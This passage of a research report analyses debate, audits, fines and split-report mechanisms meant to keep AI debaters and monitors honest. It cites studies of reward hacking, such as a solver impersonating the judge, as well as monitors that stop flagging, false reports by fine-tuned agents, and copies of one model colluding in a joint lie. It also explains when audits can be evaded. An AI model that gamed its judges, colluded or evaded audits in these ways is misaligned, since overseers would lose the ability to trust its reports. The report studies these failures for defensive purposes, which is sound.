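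The human therefore offers a fixed menu of schedules, one to cancel each possible bias of the actor exactly. Every schedule also permits two extreme actions, with rewards set so that the actor wants to take them only when the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the upper extreme action is 1.6. If the monitor picks the schedule for a bias of 0.2, the actor chooses θ + 0.1, as the monitor wants, whenever θ is below 0.9. Above 0.9, the actor jumps to 1.6. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.03, compared with 0.01 under the matching schedule, so the monitor prefers to pick the matching schedule honestly.

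As long as the monitor's bias stays within a known bound, the monitor has a single best choice, and the actor then chooses θ with probability 1. The human doesn't need to know either bias, but the monitor has to diagnose the actor's bias exactly. If an honest monitor's diagnosis is off by 0.05, the actor takes an extreme action 5 percent of the time.

The table sets these guarantees side by side, before any addition of audits or fines.

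| Protocol | Solution concept | Guarantee | One equilibrium or all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate with human judges | Nash equilibrium | Honest debaters | All, but only as a hope |
| Original debate with an idealized judge | Optimal play | Correct answer | All, with unlimited computation |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Nash equilibrium, by the value argument | Correct verdict at least 60% of the time, before repetition | All |
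| Prover-estimator debate | Approximate Stackelberg, prover leading | Correct on more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions | All, given stable arguments |
| Decoupled prover-verifier game | Stackelberg, verifier leading | Faithful, checkable translations | All, given true labels |
| Debate among several agents | Subgame perfect equilibrium | Everyone truthful or everyone lying | One answer, which may be false |
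| Peer prediction | Bayesian equilibrium | Honest answers, with no equilibrium paying more | One; others may exist |
| Peer scoring by type | Bayesian equilibrium | Honest reports and obedient actions | One; others may exist |
| Coupled rewards | Nash equilibrium | Actions as close to ideal as desired | Unique, given the curve of biases |
| Weak monitor with a menu | Best choice by the monitor, then the actor | Ideal action | Unique, given an exact diagnosis |

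## Adding random checks and small penalties to a debate

Abreu and Matsushima designed their mechanism to remove bad equilibria, so the overseer of a debate might borrow its methods: a small random element, a decision split into many reports and a small fine for the first deviator. But their proof relies on assumptions about the players and the decision that may not hold for AI debaters.

### Tying reward to the truth

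A debater that wants only reward, like the journal editor's reviewers, has the same preferences whether an argument is sound or flawed, so no dictator lottery can make it reveal which it is. The overseer can instead use an *audit*, a resource-intensive check of the truth that it carries out with a small, announced probability. If the overseer rewards answers that the audit shows to be correct, the debater earns more by answering "flawed" when the argument is flawed and "sound" when it is sound.

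Rare audits normally require heavy penalties. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers an AI agent that gains V if a bad proposal gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. When misleading reports take the same effort as honest ones, misreporting doesn't pay as long as

p(V + L) ≥ V,

where p is the chance of detection. Suppose V is 200 and the overseer detects 2 percent of misreports. The loss then has to be at least 9,800. If the overseer can't impose a loss above 100, it has to catch two-thirds of the misreports. Splitting the decision might let it keep both the audit rate and the penalties low.

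Audits can lose their effect entirely if the model's own report determines what the overseer checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines models that report which factors influenced their answers, under an overseer that mostly checks the factors they call important. A model can then avoid checks by reporting that nothing mattered. When the overseer kept 10 percent of its audit budget for checks that ignored the report, truthful reporting beat reporting no factors on almost all test cases. That comparison covers only one way to lie, and the paper's theorem establishes truth as the unique best response only as the share of the budget for such checks approaches 100 percent.

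An overseer also has to keep auditing after the audits stop finding anything. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write code and another to flag errors in it. Penalties that make the first model honest leave the second with few errors to catch, so it has less incentive to check. Midway through one run with fixed rewards, the second model flagged nothing 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose a random review that neither model controls. A judge reviews every flagged answer, and reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The overseer makes the random draw after the answer and the flagging decision are final.

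Random review still doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose a misleading answer adds 1 to the model's reward, a bad verdict lowers it by 100, and the judge reviews 2 percent of unflagged answers. The judge condemns 90 percent of the wrong answers it reviews and 10 percent of the right ones. If the second model flags nothing, the average penalty is 1.8 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a right one, so an honest answer earns 0.6 more than a misleading one. But if the second model flags so many right answers that the judge reviews 20 percent of them, the average penalty for a right answer rises to 2, and a misleading answer earns more.

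### Two models, 250 reports and a 2 percent audit

In an example constructed for this report, two models read an argument that both know to be flawed. The judge leans towards approval and pays each model 200 if both say "sound", 100 if both say "flawed" and nothing if they disagree. The overseer wants them to say "flawed", but agreeing on "sound" is an equilibrium and pays twice as much as agreeing on "flawed".

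The overseer changes the rules as follows:

- Each model privately gives a reference answer and then 250 numbered reports, all on the same question.
- The overseer draws one of the 250 positions, and the judge pays according to the two reports in that position.
- With probability 2 percent, the overseer audits the argument and pays 100 to each model whose reference answer is correct.
- The overseer compares each model's reports with the *other* model's reference answer. A model pays a fine of 1 if its first departure comes no later than the other model's first departure.

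The first round of elimination removes false reference answers. A model that corrects a false reference gains 2 on average from the audit. The correction doesn't change the judge's payment, which depends only on the later reports. It also doesn't change where the model's own reports depart from the reference they are checked against, because the overseer compares them with the other model's reference. Its only other possible effect is to change where the other model's reports depart from the corrected reference, which can cost the first model at most the fine of 1. A true reference is therefore better by at least 1, whatever the other model does.

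From then on, both references are "flawed", so any report of "sound" is a departure. The remaining rounds go through the reports in order. The table shows the effect of switching report k from "sound" to "flawed" once all earlier reports are truthful.

| | Other model says "sound" in report k | Other model says "flawed" in report k |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's payment | loses 0.8 | gains 0.4 |
| Fine | saves 1 | saves 1, or postpones it |
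| Total gain | 0.2 | at least 0.4 |

After 251 rounds, the only strategy each model has left is to be truthful throughout. Each earns 102 on average, and neither is fined. Two players are enough because both get nothing when there is a mismatch. The same rules work when the argument is sound. In that case, the judge's leaning helps the overseer, and the smaller gain at each report rises to 0.6.

With 250 reports, the fine has to be between 0.8, the value of matching one false report, and 2, the audit incentive. At 0.7, two models that always say "sound" have no reason to change. At 2.5, a false reference answer might save a model more in fines than it loses in audit payments, so the first round fails. If the overseer halves the audit rate to 1 percent, the upper limit falls to 1. A fine of 0.9 still works, but two of the margins shrink to 0.1. At an audit rate of 0.8 percent, no fine works.

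An overseer that wants fewer audits therefore needs more reports. In the next table, the fine is half the audit incentive and the audit payment stays at 100.

| Audit rate | Incentive for a true reference answer | Fine | Fewest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 41 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 201 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 401 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4,001 |

### Checking the reports directly

If the overseer learns the truth in an audit, it could compare the 250 reports with the truth instead of with reference answers. Matsushima (2018), in *Implementation without Expected Utility*, analysed such a design for a planner who always learns the state after making the decision. Players submit many reports on the state, and the planner draws one to decide. Once the state is known, the first player to have lied pays a small fine, and players pay a tiny extra amount for every lie. With three or more players,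 the planner can implement any rule exactly, however low the limit on payments. Two players are enough if neither could gain by misreporting their own information while the other tells the truth.

Matsushima's players only have to prefer more money to less and respond gradually to changes in money and probability. They don't have to judge gambles by their average payoff. One report among K can shift the outcome probabilities by at most 1/K, so with enough reports the fine outweighs that shift. The argument covers players who overweight small probabilities, provided the weight falls to zero as the probability does.

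An overseer that audits only 2 percent of the time can adapt this to the two models. Suppose it fines a model 100 when an audit shows that the model's first false report came no later than the other's. The expected fine is 2, while matching a false report is still worth 0.8. Telling the truth then gains 1.2 if the other model lies in that position and at least 0.4 if it doesn't. The smallest margin is 0.4, compared with 0.2 in the version with reference answers, and the design needs one fewer round. The advantage of reference answers is that the fine of 1 applies in every play, which gives a learner a much less noisy signal than a fine of 100 that applies in one play out of 50.

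Matsushima's earlier work on long-term contracts showed that partners in many games can achieve almost the outcome they want even when the fine times the probability of verification is less than the gain from a single deviation. They make their behaviour in a final stretch depend on how many of them were first to deviate earlier, and the contract fines only the last to deviate within that stretch. Partners must be able to see each other's actions, so models that report in secret can't use this method.

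An audit may also reveal only part of the truth, and players could then all tell the same lie about the rest. Matsushima (2020), in *Partial ex-post verifiability and unique implementation of social choice functions*, shows when a limited check is enough. In one of his examples, each player knows the financial condition of one company in a row, and only the condition of company 0 later becomes public. Neighbouring companies can't be in opposite extreme conditions. Player 1 has to report before learning about company 0, so any lie might be the one condition that the public record rules out. Once this makes player 1 truthful, player 1's report can be used to check player 2's in the same way, and so on down the row.

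The chain relies on each player reporting private information before learning what the others know. Two models that read the same argument at the same time have no stage at which to do this. An overseer could create one by first showing each model a different part of the evidence.

### Steps of an argument are not pieces of a decision

The stake in each report is small only because the overseer asks the same question 250 times and draws one report at random to decide the judge's payment. Each report therefore has a 1 in 250 chance of deciding it. The steps of a long argument can't serve as pieces in the same way, because each step makes a different claim, and one false claim can make the conclusion false. A model that lies only in that step could gain the whole 200, so a fine of 1 wouldn't deter it.

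Random checks of steps have a similar limit. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, study long computations that repeatedly use answers from an outside source, such as human judgement. Their protocol works if the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same unless more than a certain share of those answers change. If that share is 5 percent, anyone who wants a false result has to falsify more than 5 percent of the answers, and 100 random checks will find at least one false answer more than 99 percent of the time. But if a single false answer among 250 can change the result, 100 checks will find it only 40 percent of the time.

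When the computation is robust, the verifier needs to do very little of it. In experiments with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, Guan and colleagues' verifier made a median of about 76 calls itself. Unlike debate, their protocol doesn't need a truthful opponent. It relies on *rewinding*, in which the verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model can't base an answer on earlier questions. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

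An overseer could collect the 250 reports by rewinding too, but it would have to tell the model the number of each report. Otherwise, a model couldn't change its first report without changing the rest. Suppose both models always said "sound". A model that switched to saying "flawed" 1 percent of the time would lose 2 from the judge and save only 0.01 in fines, so agreement on "sound" would be an equilibrium again.

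Training can recreate this problem even with numbered reports. A neural network uses the same weights to answer all 250 nearly identical questions. If an update makes "flawed" more likely in every report at once, the model loses 200 from the judge and saves only 1, so training will push it back to "sound". Splitting the decision works only for a learner that can change one report without changing the later ones.

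### Penalties in a zero-sum debate

The guarantee that all equilibria of a two-player debate have the same value depends on the players' rewards adding up to a constant. A penalty that depends only on a model's own message preserves this guarantee. If the overseer gave the same amount to the model's opponent, the total reward would be constant again, and the opponent's incentives wouldn't change because it can't affect the amount. The game with the penalty therefore has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game. An audit reward for a correct reference answer is harmless for the same reason.

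This argument doesn't cover a first-deviator fine, because that fine depends on both models' messages. The overseer can keep the total constant by making the first deviator pay the other model, with no payment if they tie. In the example, this requires a stronger audit incentive relative to the fine, because correcting a false reference might turn a payment received into a payment owed, a swing of twice the fine. The fine then has to lie between 0.8 and 1.

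This fine is of little use in a zero-sum debate, however, because the debaters can't both gain from a joint lie. The main danger in such a debate is that dishonest arguments may win more often. Suppose an honest debater beats a dishonest one 40 percent of the time and a win is worth 1. Dishonesty then raises a debater's expected payoff by 0.1, whatever the opponent does. Honesty becomes dominant if random audits give it an expected reward of more than 0.1. If the overseer audits 2 percent of debates, the reward for honesty in an audited debate therefore has to be more than 5.

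In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the value of an opponent and the need for penalties. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution is wrong. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

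Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
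|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

This result depended on a small penalty. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then penalized the critic in proportion to the number of words over a limit, and limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Each debater's penalties depended only on its own output, so the game remained equivalent to a constant-sum one. The penalties also didn't depend on the truth, so the experiment doesn't show how an audit would perform.

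An overseer must be more careful with penalties that one agent can trigger against another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents with harmful fine-tuning filed mostly false reports about others in two of its settings and made a simple penalty scheme ineffective. More fine-tuning produced more false reports. In the example with 250 reports, a false reference answer could similarly make an honest model pay the fine. Only the audit prevents this, by making false reference answers unprofitable.

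### Debaters who don't know the answer

The example assumes that both models know the argument is flawed. Suppose instead that sound and flawed arguments are equally common, and that each model forms an independent impression that is right 90 percent of the time. An honest reference answer now gains 1.6 on average, still more than the fine of 1. But the two models' honest reference answers conflict 18 percent of the time, so neither model can be sure which reports will count as departures.

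Suppose one model gives an honest reference and then always says "sound". The other thinks the argument is flawed and considers opening with "flawed". This avoids the fine in the 82 percent of cases where the first model's reference is also "flawed", but incurs it in the other 18 percent. The average saving is 0.64, less than the 0.8 that the model gives up by not matching, so agreement on "sound" is an equilibrium again. With 250 reports and a fine of 1, each impression would have to be right about 95 percent of the time for the saving to exceed the loss. Using more reports would also achieve this, but honest models would still be fined whenever their impressions conflicted.

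The auditor's mistakes also weaken the incentive. If the models know the truth and the auditor is right only 75 percent of the time, a true reference answer gains 1 on average, which no longer exceeds the fine. If the auditor's mistakes are predictable, the models earn more by reproducing them than by telling the truth.

Sometimes debaters know that a claim is false but can't find the flaw, as in the factoring example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. An audit of the final answer can still reward them for saying it is false. For this audit, the overseer needs its own way to establish the answer, such as waiting to see whether a piece of software fails.

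Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the trainers used the correct answer in every case, equivalent to an audit rate of 100 percent. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy. This supports rewarding the critic directly for matching the reference answer, rather than for its effect on a weak judge.

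Debaters can help a judge only if they know more than it does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems, without training them. In three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the critic raised the judge's score on this task by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge and made no difference to its score. Those judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

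### Copies that lie together

In the example, both models could give true reference answers and then say "sound" 250 times. Each would receive 200 from the judge and 2 from the audit and pay a fine of 1, for a total of 201. Honest models earn only 102 each. Iterated dominance, which assumes that each model chooses separately, rules out this plan because each model would do better by changing its own first report.

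People who want to deviate jointly need a binding agreement, as the buyer and the broker did. Two copies of one model may not need one, because they may reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice will compare 201 with 102 and lie.

Sharing weights during training doesn't necessarily have this effect. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, but the roles had opposed rewards, so the model couldn't raise their total reward from the judge by coordinating. In a game where lying together raised the total, training would favour the joint lie if both roles learned from the total, but would push each role towards its own best reply if it learned only from its own reward.

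The overseer could look for signs of coordination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate AI agents to watch for unusually stable patterns of behaviour and respond by forcing random choices or calling in a human reviewer. In the example, the most profitable joint plan is easy to spot because the reference answers contradict all the reports. But the models could hide it by lying in their reference answers too. They would lose the audit payment of 2 and save the fine of 1, and each would still earn 200.

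Using different models may make it harder for them to coordinate by reasoning identically, and it may also improve the checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, pairs of same-sized models from different families gave the best signal of whether an answer was correct. A stronger checker did help on a set of trivia questions. However, these experiments measured honest mistakes, and different models could still learn to lie together if lying were rewarded.

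To remove the incentive itself, the overseer has to ensure that the two models earn more by telling the truth than by lying together. The judge pays each model 100 less for agreeing on the truth, so the audit has to make up that difference. Larger payments for reference answers don't help, because the models can collect them and still lie in the reports. The overseer could instead pay the models when the drawn report is correct. At an audit rate of 2 percent, a payment above 5,000 would make two honest models better off than two lying ones.

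### Randomizing the reward and leaving the action alone

In the 1992 mechanism, the designer sometimes chooses the outcome at random. Suppose a company uses the two models to decide on a million changes to its software each year. If it copied the mechanism literally and made 2 percent of these decisions at random, that would be 20,000 a year.

The company can avoid the small error of virtual implementation because a model in training responds to its reward, which the company sets separately from what it does with the software. It can audit 2 percent of the decisions and adjust only the rewards. The classical designer can't do this because dictator lotteries work only by changing the outcome.

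In the same way, the company can use the drawn report only to set rewards and act on the majority of reports. Suppose the models have learned to tell the truth in the first 200 reports but still lie in the last 50. Acting on the drawn report would lead to the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, while acting on the majority would always lead to the right one. The company could even skip the draw and set each model's reward to its average over all 250 positions, which gives the models the same incentives with less noise.

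This works only if the models care about reward. Bergemann and colleagues stress that training may give an AI system preferences that its designers can't observe. Suppose a model wants the company to accept the flawed software, apart from any reward it would earn. Splitting the reward into 250 parts doesn't weaken that preference. The company would have to either let the drawn report decide the action, and so tolerate some wrong decisions, or offer rewards large enough to outweigh the preference.

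### Small fines or large rewards

Borrowing the mechanism makes the most sense when the overseer can check a small share of answers accurately, the models usually know the answer, and the size of payments is limited. AI agents that act for different owners and pay fines in real money might fit this description. The plain audit at the start of this section needed a loss of 9,800 to deter a lie worth 200. With 250 reports, no payment from the audit exceeds 100, and telling the truth is still the only strategy that survives. The long list of reports is also less of a burden for software than for people, since a program can easily submit thousands.

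The argument against this is that rewards in training are usually just numbers. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising them need not cost money and that they have no natural upper limit. An overseer could therefore ask for one report, audit it 2 percent of the time, and give a reward of 20,000 if the audit shows that it is correct. By telling the truth, a model would gain 400 on average from the audit and lose at most 200 from the judge. Truth would therefore be dominant in a single round, and neither model would have to predict what the other will do. Two copies that acted together would also prefer the truth, which would give each of them 500, compared with 200 for the joint lie.

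A large, rare reward is noisy, but the larger margin more than offsets the noise. A 2 percent chance of 20,000 has a standard deviation of 2,800, so by the rough method used earlier for noisy learners, a model would need about 200 plays to detect an advantage of 200. In the version with 250 reports, the models have to detect advantages as small as 0.2, one report after another. That is a thousandth of the judge's top payment of 200. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single vote by the judge moved the reward by an eighth of its range, a share 125 times as large.
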